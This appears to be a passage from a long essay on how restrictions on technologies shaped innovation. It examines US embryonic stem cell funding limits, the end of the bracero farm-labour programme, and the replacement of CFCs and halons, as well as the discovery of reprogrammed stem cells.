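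The number of American papers per year had recovered by 2007, but a field's knowledge depends on all the papers published so far. The yearly shortfalls from 2001 to 2006 add up to about two and a half years of expected American output. Americans did not make this up later, because their output only returned to the expected level. Whether the loss mattered depends on whether foreign scientists published the same findings, which Americans could then read. Furman and colleagues' estimate cannot show whether this happened, because it measures American output relative to foreign output and would also fall if foreign scientists published more.

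Two groups of American scientists fared better than the rest. One was scientists at the top 25 universities, where output fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Output at other institutions fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and its scientists kept separate laboratories so that they spent no federal money on ineligible cell lines. The other group was scientists who worked with foreign colleagues. Their joint output fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

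Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded more optimistically that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They recorded where each author worked for 79,939 stem cell articles, 1,847 of which were about human embryonic cells. Between 1999 and 2010, scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the embryonic articles, compared with 29% of other stem cell articles and 34% of articles on RNA interference.

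The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 articles on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the field began in late 1998. An average over all 1,847 articles therefore mostly reflects later years, when Americans had found other funding, and provides almost no evidence about 2001–2003, when Furman and colleagues found the largest losses. The studies still disagree about 2004–2007. This may be due to the method, since counting citations to 16 older papers misses any research that did not build on them, including the work on reprogrammed adult cells that began to appear in 2006.

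Vakili and colleagues also found an apparent effect of much stricter rules. They classified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained, typically because the law forbade research on human embryonic stem cells but allowed it on other stem cells. Scientists in these countries contributed to 28% of articles on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells, about 60% less than expected. This is a simple comparison of shares, and countries that ban such research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. Still, the contrast with the United States suggests that withholding public money reduces a country's research much less than a ban does.

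### What it cost California to fill the gap

Several American states used their own money to replace the missing federal funds. California's programme was the largest, at $3 billion over ten years from 2004. Staudt and a co-author, in *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, used synthetic control to estimate what California would have published without it. They found that the state produced 20% more stem cell publications than this estimate, with little change in their average quality. *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* (2015) reports a separate comparison of four state programmes, which found that California and Connecticut both increased their share of the field's publications.

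Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007, publications rose steeply in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. Some of the scientists may have moved from other states, so an increase in one state is not necessarily an increase for the country. State money also came too late to have started the national recovery, because American output had begun to rebound in 2004 and the first state grants for research projects date from December 2005. Private donors and foreign partners are better explanations for the rebound.

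The new arrangements continued after the restriction ended. President Obama lifted it in 2009, and Stanford Medicine's *Stanford researchers celebrate Prop 14 win* (2020) reports that Californians approved another $5.5 billion for stem cell research in 2020.

### Harvests without the braceros

The third episode was the end of the bracero programme, a set of agreements between the United States and Mexico that allowed American farmers to hire Mexican labourers (braceros) on short contracts from 1942 to 1964. The US government ended the programme mainly because it believed that the braceros were holding down the wages of American farm workers. Although this was not an ethical refusal of a technology, the case is useful here because a law suddenly removed an important input, and some growers had a machine to replace it while others did not.

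*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had hired few or none. The states that had relied on them most lost roughly a third of their hired seasonal workers. If growers had changed nothing else, wages in a typical one of these states should have risen by about 12%. The study found no rise in wages or in the employment of American workers. Instead, growers changed how they harvested or how much they produced.

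A machine that roughly doubled the tomato harvest per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers bought one while braceros were available. When the programme ended, Californian growers adopted it very quickly. There was no such change in Ohio, where farmers had employed hardly any braceros. For other crops, the outcome depended on whether a machine existed.

| Crops | Machine available in 1964 | Production in states that had relied on braceros |
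|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, cotton | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | For part of the work | Larger and longer fall |
| Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus | Nothing comparable | Large, lasting fall for five of the six |

Even for tomatoes, the machine was only a partial substitute, because it was too rough for the delicate ones sold fresh. "Lasting" here means until about 1970, when the production figures end. The fall is also measured relative to other states, so some of the lettuce and celery may have come from elsewhere.

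In Congress, representatives of the states that employed the most braceros supported the programme to the end, and the votes that defeated it came from states that did not depend on it. This suggests that farmers still needed the programme when it ended, and did not let it lapse because machines had already replaced the workers.

San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found that inventors also responded. San counted harvesting and mowing patents for 16 crops. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. Right after the programme ended, patents rose for the crops that had depended most on foreign workers, and they stayed high for more than 15 years.

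Yet the new inventions did not make up for the lost workers. San also examined farm values, which reflect the profits buyers expect from the farms. Among the states that had used braceros, farm values fell more in counties that had relied more on braceros. This is evidence for the weak version of Porter's hypothesis and against the strong version, since the restriction stimulated invention but left the farmers worse off, a loss that the patents alone would not have shown.

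### Three kinds of rerouting

People found very different ways round the restriction in each episode. Chemical firms developed other substances. Stem cell scientists found other funders, or colleagues abroad, and often kept using the same method. Farmers bought machines if they could, and otherwise produced less.

Someone who objects to destroying embryos would accept only a detour that avoids destroying them. A firm that switches to another refrigerant has stopped doing what the treaty forbids, but a scientist who derives a new cell line with a donor's money has obeyed the funding rule and still destroyed an embryo. The American recovery therefore shows how quickly scientists can replace lost funding, but it is poor evidence of how well they could have managed without embryos.

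The rule did have some effect on the work it targeted. A study by Moon and Cho, cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that the American share of research on deriving new cell lines fell by about 6% relative to the American share of other embryonic research. Scientists in countries with looser rules put more effort into deriving lines, especially between 2002 and 2005. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a mark in the field.

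Loopholes like these made the restriction less burdensome, but they also weakened the incentive to find a method that avoided the objection. The Montreal Protocol had fewer loopholes because it restricted trade with countries that had not joined. A firm could not expect to escape the treaty by moving production abroad, so it had more reason to develop a substitute. This pattern fits the theory of induced innovation, but three episodes that differ in many other ways cannot prove it.

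How long people took to adjust depended on what was already available. Tomato growers could buy a machine that was already on sale. American stem cell scientists needed about three years to begin their recovery because they had to raise money and equip separate laboratories. Patents on CFC substitutes rose noticeably after two years, but a patent usually comes well before a product goes on sale.

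### The missing side of the account

Papers and patents measure effort and some of its results, but not capability. A patent on a refrigerant that never leaves the laboratory counts as much as a patent on one that cools millions of homes, and a paper on a cell line too contaminated for use in patients counts as much as one that brings a treatment closer. Only the farm studies come close to measuring capability, because they include harvests and land values, and their results are the least encouraging.

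The studies are also too short to detect a small permanent slowdown. Furman and colleagues could follow the policy for only roughly six years. In the earlier example of growth cut from 10% a year to 9%, output after six years is only about 5% below what it would otherwise have been, a gap they could easily have missed.

None of the studies measures what people would have achieved without having to work around the restriction. Dugoua comes closest. She reports that 75% of the organisations that patented on CFC substitutes never patented on the comparison chemicals, so the rise in patents on substitutes probably did not reduce patenting on the comparison chemicals. But the chemists may have come from research on plastics, lubricants or medicines, and her data would not show what those fields lost. The engineers who designed harvesting machines may also have come from other work, and the studies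 do not measure that loss either. California could have spent its $3 billion for stem cells on something else, and whatever that would have achieved is part of the loss caused by the federal restriction.

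## How CFCs were replaced, and what the replacements could not do

Nearly forty years after governments agreed to limit CFCs, the replacements match their performance much more closely in some uses than in others. Dugoua's patent counts do not measure how well refrigerators, asthma inhalers or aircraft fire extinguishers work without CFCs compared with how they worked before.

### Why people used CFCs, and why they gave them up

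Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found a family of compounds, the CFCs, that boiled at temperatures suitable for refrigeration, did not burn, were barely toxic and hardly reacted with anything. CFC-12 became the standard refrigerant. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronics, and they filled fire extinguishers with halons, closely related compounds that contain bromine.

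CFCs are stable, which made them safe indoors but also lets them survive for decades, long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

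The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end their use by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996 for CFCs and the start of 1994 for halons. Developing countries had until 2010. Countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

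### Sprays and circuit boards

Spray makers were the first to replace CFCs, and many of them benefited. Propane and butane propel hairspray or paint as well as CFCs do and cost much less. But they are flammable, so manufacturers had to rebuild their filling plants. Some sprays still depend on fluorinated gases. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), the expert body that advises the treaty's members on substitutes, puts this use at about 45,000 tonnes of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2021, not counting inhalers.

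Electronics firms used CFC-113 to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. Scientists at Raytheon, an American defence manufacturer, initially thought they could not eliminate it, but then adopted a reusable cleaning agent based on terpenes, a group of plant oils. They found that the change raised average product quality and lowered running costs. Michael Porter chose Raytheon as an example of a rule that pays for itself, so the case may not be typical. Other firms changed the solder chemistry so that most boards needed no cleaning, which removed a step from production. CFC-113 kept an advantage only in specialised work, such as the precision cleaning of aerospace and military parts, for which the panel reports that there are still few suitable alternatives.

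### Refrigerators and foam

American and Japanese manufacturers switched household refrigerators from CFC-12 to HFC-134a in the first half of the 1990s. German firms, encouraged by Greenpeace, began selling models that ran on isobutane in 1993, and most of the world has since switched to it. Isobutane is flammable, but a household refrigerator usually holds less than 100 grams of it. The average new American refrigerator's energy use fell from about 900 kilowatt-hours a year in 1990 to a little over 500 in the early 2000s. Efficiency standards drove much of this improvement and would have applied to CFC models too, so the figures show only that replacing CFCs did not prevent it.

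According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, carbon dioxide has become the leading refrigerant for supermarkets in cooler countries, and ammonia for industrial plants. Carbon dioxide needs high pressure and performs less well in some climates, ammonia is toxic, and propane is flammable. These limits matter most in large systems, in crowded buildings and when engineers convert old equipment. The panel concludes that no ideal refrigerant exists. People can still cool almost anything they could cool with CFCs, but engineers have to match the refrigerant to the job, and technicians need training to handle flammable or toxic refrigerants.

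In insulating foam, the gas in the bubbles does part of the insulating. Pentane, which is cheap and flammable, has largely taken over in foam for refrigerators. Factories that make extruded polystyrene, a major type of foam, need 18 to 36 months to convert to flammable foaming agents. Water is also cheap and reacts with the foam mixture to produce carbon dioxide, but the resulting foam insulates less well, so manufacturers seldom use it in household refrigerators, which must meet strict energy standards. For extruded polystyrene boards that need the highest insulation, the panel knows of no agent without fluorine. Builders can often make up for weaker foam by using a thicker layer, which takes up some space, so the loss is small.

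### Inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses liquefied gas to shoot a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Because patients breathe in the propellant, a new one needs years of toxicity testing. Companies must then reformulate each drug and run new trials. Governments therefore exempted inhalers from the 1996 deadline as an "essential use" and renewed the exemptions each year. American regulators approved the first inhaler with an HFC propellant in 1996, but patients could still buy CFC versions of albuterol, the most common asthma reliever, until the end of 2008. Some other countries kept their exemptions into the 2010s.

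The new inhalers were medically at least as good as the old ones. One company's HFC version of the steroid beclometasone produced finer particles that reached deeper into the lungs, and patients needed only about half the dose.

HFC albuterol inhalers cost more than the CFC inhalers they replaced, because the HFC versions were under patent and the cheap generics all contained CFCs. A study led by Anupam Jena, described in Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*, followed about 147,000 privately insured Americans with asthma. Their average payment per albuterol inhaler rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban on CFC inhalers, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. The researchers estimated that each $10 increase reduced the share of adults using the drug by about 0.9 percentage points and the share of children by about 0.5. They found no effect on hospital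 admissions or emergency visits. Uninsured patients, whom the study did not cover, faced larger increases.

The editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, where the study appeared, doubted that the ban had been worthwhile. In a note quoted in OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015), they wrote that companies had used the ban to raise prices. If so, the cost came less from the ban itself than from its combination with patent law. Because patents expire, that also made the cost temporary, but American regulators did not approve the first generic HFC versions of albuterol until 2020, more than eleven years after the CFC inhalers disappeared.

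By then, a second change of propellant had begun, because HFCs warm the climate. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that metered-dose inhalers deliver more than 43 billion doses a year, about 70% of all inhaled doses. Of the two new propellants it describes, HFC-152a cuts an inhaler's carbon footprint by about 90% but burns more easily than the propellant it replaces, so factories need new fire protection. The other, HFO-1234ze(E), has almost no warming effect but may fall under planned European restrictions on fluorinated chemicals. At least ten companies are working on inhalers that use one or both, and the first such inhaler has gone on sale in the United Kingdom. Development takes eight to ten years, and the panel fears that small manufacturers in poorer countries will not be able to afford it.

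Some patients could avoid the problem by using dry powder inhalers, which need no propellant. In India, metered-dose inhalers account for only a quarter of doses, and simple powder devices supply most of the rest. A country can therefore treat most of its asthma patients without metered-dose inhalers. But powder does not suit everyone, and the panel notes that replacing all metered-dose inhalers would take much time and money.

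### Fire suppression in aircraft

Most users of halon on the ground switched to something else. In 1993 and 1994, the treaty's halon experts reviewed the first requests to keep making it and found that almost all the uses had alternatives, at least in new buildings and equipment, and that recycled halon could supply the rest. The alternatives have drawbacks. For example, systems that smother a fire with inert gas do not harm the atmosphere, but they need many more gas cylinders than halon systems.

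Halon 1301 puts out fires at very low concentrations and leaves no residue, as International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks* explains. The low concentrations matter on aircraft, which have little room for extra cylinders. The cabin's portable extinguishers used a different halon, and since 2018 newly built aircraft have carried a substitute called 2-BTP instead. But the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that engines and cargo holds still rely on halon 1301, even in new designs, despite more than thirty years of research. The only candidate for cargo holds is a half-and-half blend of 2-BTP and carbon dioxide, which no aircraft manufacturer or aviation authority has approved.

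Industrial countries stopped producing halon for fire suppression in 1994, so airlines rely on recycled halon. The panel has made four estimates of how long the supply will last.

| Year of estimate | World stock of halon 1301 (tonnes) | Part available for reuse (tonnes) | When the available part runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
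| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Over 11 years, the latest plausible date for halon to run out has moved 17 years earlier. The panel explains that most halon sits in installed systems that owners intend to keep. When one of these leaks or goes off, its owner refills it from the available stock, so nearly all the losses come out of that stock. Scrapped ships have also supplied less than expected. A consultancy had forecast 200 to 300 tonnes a year from them, but the shipbreaking yards of Bangladesh and India reported 22 tonnes in three years, partly because owners and thieves remove the cylinders first. Governments also noted, in a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, that some holders had destroyed halon to earn carbon credits.

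Demand for halon 1301 is rising. The aviation industry's middle estimate is that new aircraft will need about 175 tonnes a year. According to a July presentation from the Ozone Secretariat (2026), aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least fifty years, well after the stock runs out.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had required aircraft designs submitted after 2024 not to use halon in cargo holds. In autumn 2025 its member states dropped that deadline and asked for a new one. They also encouraged governments to consider applying for an essential-use exemption, which would allow factories to make halon again. Aviation representatives have told the panel that they want a supply of halon for at least sixty years.

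Passengers have not lost any protection so far because the existing stock of halon has covered the need, but the stock has only postponed the capability gap. If governments permit new production, airlines will go back to relying on the production that was banned. If governments refuse and no substitute arrives, airlines will have to ground aircraft or fly with weaker protection. After 32 years without new production, halon is the clearest case of a lasting penalty in the history of the Montreal Protocol.

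### What people expected it to cost

Forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, though campaigners often cite CFCs as proof that industry exaggerates the cost of rules. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs in the United States with later estimates based on market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main gases for foam and refrigeration, but slightly too low for CFC-113, the solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. Perhaps forecasters became too hopeful about the new chemicals once firms had committed to developing them.

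Costs for the solvent exceeded the forecast, even though firms like Raytheon replaced it at a profit. Market prices reveal the shadow price, which depends on the remaining users who are most reluctant to switch. Many firms can save money by giving up a solvent while a few, such as those cleaning delicate aerospace parts, would pay a high price to keep it.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of them and too low for 6. Part of the error came from unforeseen new technology, and part came from some rules reducing pollution by less than planned and therefore costing less. For rules that relied on economic incentives, forecasts of the cost per unit were consistently too high. The American limits on CFCs belong in this group, since firms could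 trade production allowances and paid a tax on the chemicals.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) points out that even this does not prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose a regulator forecasts that four rules will cost 100 each, but three cost 80 and one costs 160. The forecasts are right on average, even though three of the four are too high.

Before the phase-out, *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, predicted that American users of refrigeration and air conditioning would pay between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years. That is between $17 and $38 a year for each person in the population at the time. More than a decade after the treaty, Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* still maintained that the treaty's costs had been substantial. Both can be right about the total without showing that people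 lost much, since even the highest estimate is a modest sum per person for continued cooling.

Forecasts about halon, the one case with hardly any possible substitutes, were too optimistic. Aviation authorities set a deadline that engineers could not meet, and experts repeatedly expected the halon stock to last longer than they now expect. Forecasts about uses with many possible substitutes were too pessimistic, and an average over all uses would hide this difference.

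### From one problem gas to the next

The replacements for CFCs are a standard example of what chemists call regrettable substitution, which means replacing a harmful substance with one that turns out to do harm of its own.

The first replacements for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which break down sooner but still destroy some ozone. Next came hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost untouched but trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The newest replacements are hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days or weeks and so cause very little warming. But some HFOs turn into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water and which ordinary treatment does not remove. HFO-1234yf, the usual refrigerant in new cars, turns into TFA almost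 entirely, whereas only a fraction of HFC-134a does.

The harms of the CFC replacements were only partly a surprise. Governments knew that HCFCs damaged ozone and accepted them as a temporary substitute. They also knew by the 1990s that HFCs caused warming, but protecting the ozone layer was more urgent. The scale of the problem then grew. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older gases, and that without new limits emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050. In October 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs by 80–85%, by 2036 in industrial countries and during the 2040s in developing ones. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year.

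It is disputed whether TFA justifies another round of replacements. Germany proposed in 2025 that the European Union classify it as toxic to reproduction, and because it persists, any mistake would be hard to undo. But the treaty's panel on environmental effects has judged the risk from these gases to be minimal at the concentrations it expects. The EU is considering a ban on PFAS, a very large class of fluorinated chemicals that includes TFA and many HFOs. In March 2026, one committee of its chemicals agency adopted a final opinion on the risks, and another issued a draft recommending restrictions with temporary exemptions for some uses. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel objects to defining the class by chemical structure, which groups refrigerants with far more toxic compounds once common in firefighting foam.

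The panel reports that the prospect of a ban is already leading some manufacturers to delay investment, and that nuclear plants in some places are still installing a recycled HFC because they doubt they could buy its cleaner successor for the next fifty years. The draft opinion also offers no exemption for the 2-BTP blend in cargo holds, which gives aircraft makers another reason to stay with halon. As with American stem cell scientists in 2001, uncertainty about the next rule is causing losses before the rule exists, and here it also keeps more harmful substances in use.

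### Does a repeated detour still count?

Suppose each refusal opens a gap that takes ten years to close. If refusals come thirty years apart, people are worse off a third of the time. If they come every ten years, the gap never closes, even though each detour would have succeeded if it had been the only one.

Americans' loss of cheap generic inhalers has come close to being a lasting one. Patients waited until 2020 for generic HFC versions of albuterol, and the United States now has quotas for HFC propellants too. Companies have already patented formulations that use the propellants replacing HFCs, so the price gap may reopen soon after it began to close.

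But only part of the cost of the later rounds comes from protecting the ozone layer. CFC-12 warms the climate about seven times as much as HFC-134a, so a world that had kept CFCs would have had even stronger reasons to give them up once it took climate change seriously. The ozone treaty is therefore responsible only for the extra cost of changing several times when one change might have been enough. German refrigerator makers avoided most of that cost by going straight to isobutane.

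Users who found a stable replacement for CFCs gave up one of the properties that had made CFCs attractive. Makers of sprays and household refrigerators accepted a gas that burns, and electronics firms stopped needing a solvent for most circuit boards. These uses no longer have a shortfall, and some firms ended up better off than before. Large cooling systems and high-performance foams still fall slightly short on cost, safety or insulation. Inhalers recovered their medical performance within about twenty years, but a low price is not yet secure. Aircraft need a fire-extinguishing agent that doesn't burn, is light and works at concentrations too low to harm people, and engineers have not found a replacement that meets all these requirements. Users who could not relax such requirements mostly stayed with fluorinated chemicals, and each new one has so far drawn its own objections.

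## Embryonic stem cells and the reprogrammed cells that partly replaced them

Stem cell scientists came much closer to a complete replacement than chemists did with CFCs, which no single substance replaced in all their uses. Nine years after scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, researchers could turn ordinary skin cells into cells so similar that specialists still argue about the differences. Many people regard this as the model case of a moral objection that led to a better method. Whether they are right depends on how much the new method relied on the old one.

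### Where the cells come from

A pluripotent cell can develop into any type of cell in the body. A human embryo has such cells for only a few days. About five days after fertilisation, the embryo is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. Inside is a small clump, called the inner cell mass, that would form the body. To make an embryonic stem cell line, scientists remove this clump, which destroys the embryo, and grow the cells in a dish. In the right conditions the cells divide indefinitely and stay pluripotent. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human lines in 1998, from embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment.

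Since a stem cell line grows without limit, one embryo can supply many patients. *Clinical trial highlights*, a review of cell therapies for Parkinson's disease, describes how manufacturers can grow large quantities of cells from a single embryo, test a sample of each batch and freeze the rest. This may reassure people who weigh the harm against the benefit, but the number of patients treated makes no difference to someone with a side-constraint against killing embryos.

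### What American law did and did not forbid

Deriving a stem cell line from a human embryo has never been a federal crime, although a few states have made it one. Since 1996, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, a condition Congress attaches to the health department's annual budget, has barred federal spending on creating human embryos for research and on research that destroys them. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the government could pay for work on a line if somebody else had paid to derive it.

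President Bush's policy of August 2001 limited federal funding to research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, so that grants would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. His officials spoke of more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 21 reached researchers. President Obama could lift that limit, but not the Dickey–Wicker Amendment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes most federal money for medical research, still does not allow scientists to derive lines in projects it supports (NIH notice, 2026).

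This arrangement is close to Nozick's idea of a side-constraint, because the government refused to take part in destroying embryos but did not try to minimise the number that others destroyed.

### From 24 genes to four

Biologists had long known that a specialised cell can return to an embryonic state. In the 1960s John Gurdon produced adult frogs by moving the nuclei of tadpole gut cells into eggs, and in 1996 Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an udder cell. Japanese researchers reported in 2001 that fusing a mouse's body cell with an embryonic stem cell had a similar effect. So both eggs and embryonic stem cells had to contain something that resets a cell, but nobody knew what it was.

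Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University guessed that the genes that keep an embryonic stem cell pluripotent could also make another cell pluripotent. They listed 24 candidate genes. Other scientists had already found that some of these, such as Oct3/4, Sox2 and Nanog, maintain pluripotency in early embryos and embryonic stem cells. Other genes on the list, including c-Myc and Klf4, are often overactive in tumours and help embryonic stem cells keep multiplying. The rest were active mainly in embryonic stem cells, and Yamanaka's laboratory had found several of them by searching gene databases.

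Takahashi and Yamanaka also needed a way to spot a rare success among many thousands of failures. They bred mice in which a gene for drug resistance switched on only in cells where the gene Fbx15 was active. Fbx15 is active in mouse embryonic stem cells but not in fibroblasts, the connective-tissue cells they wanted to convert. If they added the drug to a dish of fibroblasts from these mice, only cells that had moved towards the embryonic state would survive. Their 2006 paper in *Cell* describes the experiments that followed.

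1. They used viruses to insert each of the 24 genes into fibroblasts on its own. No cells survived the drug.
2. They inserted all 24 together. This produced 22 surviving colonies, and some of them looked and grew like embryonic stem cells.
3. They repeated the experiment 24 times, leaving out a different gene each time. Ten of the genes appeared to matter, and those ten by themselves worked better than the full set.
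4. They left out each of the ten in turn. Without Oct3/4 or Klf4 they got no colonies, and without Sox2 only a few. Without c-Myc, colonies grew but did not look like embryonic stem cells. Leaving out any of the other six made little difference.
5. They inserted only these four genes and got about as many colonies as with ten.

There are 10,626 ways to choose four genes from 24, and the two scientists did not know beforehand that they would need four. By removing one gene at a time, they found the essential ones in only 34 tests. They then injected the resulting cells into mice, a standard test of pluripotency, and the cells grew into tumours containing many kinds of tissue. They named the cells induced pluripotent stem cells, though many people call them reprogrammed cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team reported that the same four genes worked in human skin cells. On the same day, Thomson's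 laboratory reported human reprogrammed cells made with four genes, two of which were also in Yamanaka's set.

Removing genes one at a time worked because research on embryonic stem cells had already narrowed the candidates to 24. A mouse has roughly 1,500 genes that mainly switch other genes on and off, too many to insert into one cell and remove one by one, and there are more than 200 billion ways to choose four of them. The same research also supplied the drug test and the standard for judging success. But most of it used mouse embryonic stem cells, which two laboratories had first isolated in 1981 and which no American restriction ever covered.

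### Did the restrictions lead to the discovery?

Supporters of Bush's policy welcomed reprogramming as a vindication, and Yamanaka's words give them some support. In a 2007 *New York Times* interview, he recalled looking at an embryo and realising how little it differed from his daughters. He thought, "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research", and that there had to be another way. Louttit (2026) quotes the interview in *Public Comment*, written for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research organisation.

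The interview is good evidence that a moral objection helped bring about the discovery, but much weaker evidence that a legal restriction did. Yamanaka had chosen reprogramming as the goal of his first laboratory, in Nara, by about 2000, before Bush announced his policy. He also worked in Japan, so any rule that influenced him was more likely to be a Japanese one. Scientists there had to go through a slow approval process before they could use human embryonic cells. He has also given practical reasons for his choice. Many large groups were already trying to turn embryonic stem cells into specialised tissue, and a small new laboratory had a better chance attempting the reverse. Cells made from a patient's own skin might also escape rejection by the immune system.

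Thomson succeeded at nearly the same time, which makes it even harder to credit reprogrammed cells to one country's rules or one man's conscience. He already had human embryonic lines that qualified for federal money, so the policy gave him less reason than most to look for a substitute. But both men felt some moral unease. Louttit also quotes Thomson as saying that anyone who isn't at least slightly uncomfortable with embryonic research has not thought about it enough.

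The restrictions more plausibly sped up the adoption of reprogrammed cells once those cells existed. Christopher Scott, Jason Owen-Smith and their colleagues examined more than 2,000 stem cell papers for a 2011 study in *Cell*. Conger (2011), in *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS cell research*, reports that they counted two papers on human reprogrammed cells in 2007 and 158 in 2010. Research on human embryonic cells had grown far more slowly, from a first paper in 1999 to 12 in 2001. Scott and his colleagues attributed the difference mainly to policy, arguing that researchers wanted cells that would not get them into political trouble.

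That is plausible, but the comparison favours reprogrammed cells. It covers three years of spread for them and only two for embryonic cells. Hundreds of scientists also knew how to grow pluripotent cells by 2007, whereas hardly anyone did in 1999. And laboratories could try the new method with only skin cells and four genes, which are much easier to obtain than embryos.

### If everyone had refused

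If every country had forbidden the destruction of human embryos from the start, Takahashi and Yamanaka could still have done their mouse experiments, and would probably still have found the four genes in 2006. Moving from mouse to human cells would have been harder. Thomson's team chose its candidate genes from those more active in human embryonic stem cells than in more specialised cells, so it would have had no list. Yamanaka's team could have tried its mouse genes in human skin cells, but human pluripotent cells need different growing conditions from mouse ones, and scientists had worked these out with embryonic lines. Yamanaka's team also judged its results by comparing them with human embryonic stem cells.

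Scientists could have learned some of this from monkeys, since Thomson had derived embryonic lines from rhesus macaques in 1995. I can't say exactly how long the delay would have been, but several years seems more likely than never.

If the refusal had covered animal embryos too, researchers would have had neither the list of 24 genes nor the test for success, and the delay could have been very long.

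Scientists kept using embryonic cells after reprogrammed cells became available. Of the 15 papers on reprogrammed cells that Scott and his colleagues found for 2008, three (20%) also reported results from embryonic cells. In 2010, 98 of 158 (62%) did. Owen-Smith told Conger that comparing the two made sense while the science of reprogrammed cells was still new. Fear of losing funding was another reason to use both, since a lawsuit was threatening federal grants for embryonic research at the time and laboratories that worked on both kinds of cell could fall back on the reprogrammed ones. Joint use therefore doesn't prove that researchers needed embryonic cells, but without embryonic cells they would have had no natural human cell to compare the reprogrammed ones with.

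Scott and his colleagues also warned that cutting funding for embryonic research would damage work on reprogrammed cells, because the same laboratories did both. In 2008 and 2009, 55 senior authors published papers using both kinds of cell, while 14 published papers using reprogrammed cells alone. This argument has probably weakened since then, because more laboratories have started using reprogrammed cells.

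A detour may thus be open to one country only because others take the route it refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a substitute takes six years to develop if researchers can read the results of people who use the forbidden method, and 15 years if nobody uses it. Anyone who studied only a country that refused alone would badly underestimate the delay if every country refused. Simple economic models that count the permitted routes have the same weakness when a permitted route depends on knowledge from a forbidden one.

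This also complicates the position of those who object to embryonic research. Louttit considers reprogrammed cells ethically acceptable, but points out that many Americans hesitated to take COVID-19 vaccines because of their links to cell lines from abortions. Reprogrammed cells contain no material from human embryos, but some of the knowledge behind them came from destroying embryos. An objector can consistently accept the cells and regret how scientists gained that knowledge, but will find it harder to cite the cells as proof that the world could have managed without embryonic research.

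### Where the two kinds of cell stand

Reprogrammed cells are now far more common in the laboratory than embryonic ones. Scientists had registered 7,844 reprogrammed lines and 1,125 embryonic ones with hPSCreg, an international registry of pluripotent cell lines, according to its *Monthly statistic from May 1, 2026*. They had added 323 reprogrammed lines and six embryonic ones in the five months since the December count. Much of this difference reflects the study of inherited diseases, for which reprogrammed cells gave scientists more capability than embryonic cells had. A researcher can take skin from a patient and grow the affected tissue in a dish, without having to find an embryo that carries the same mutation.

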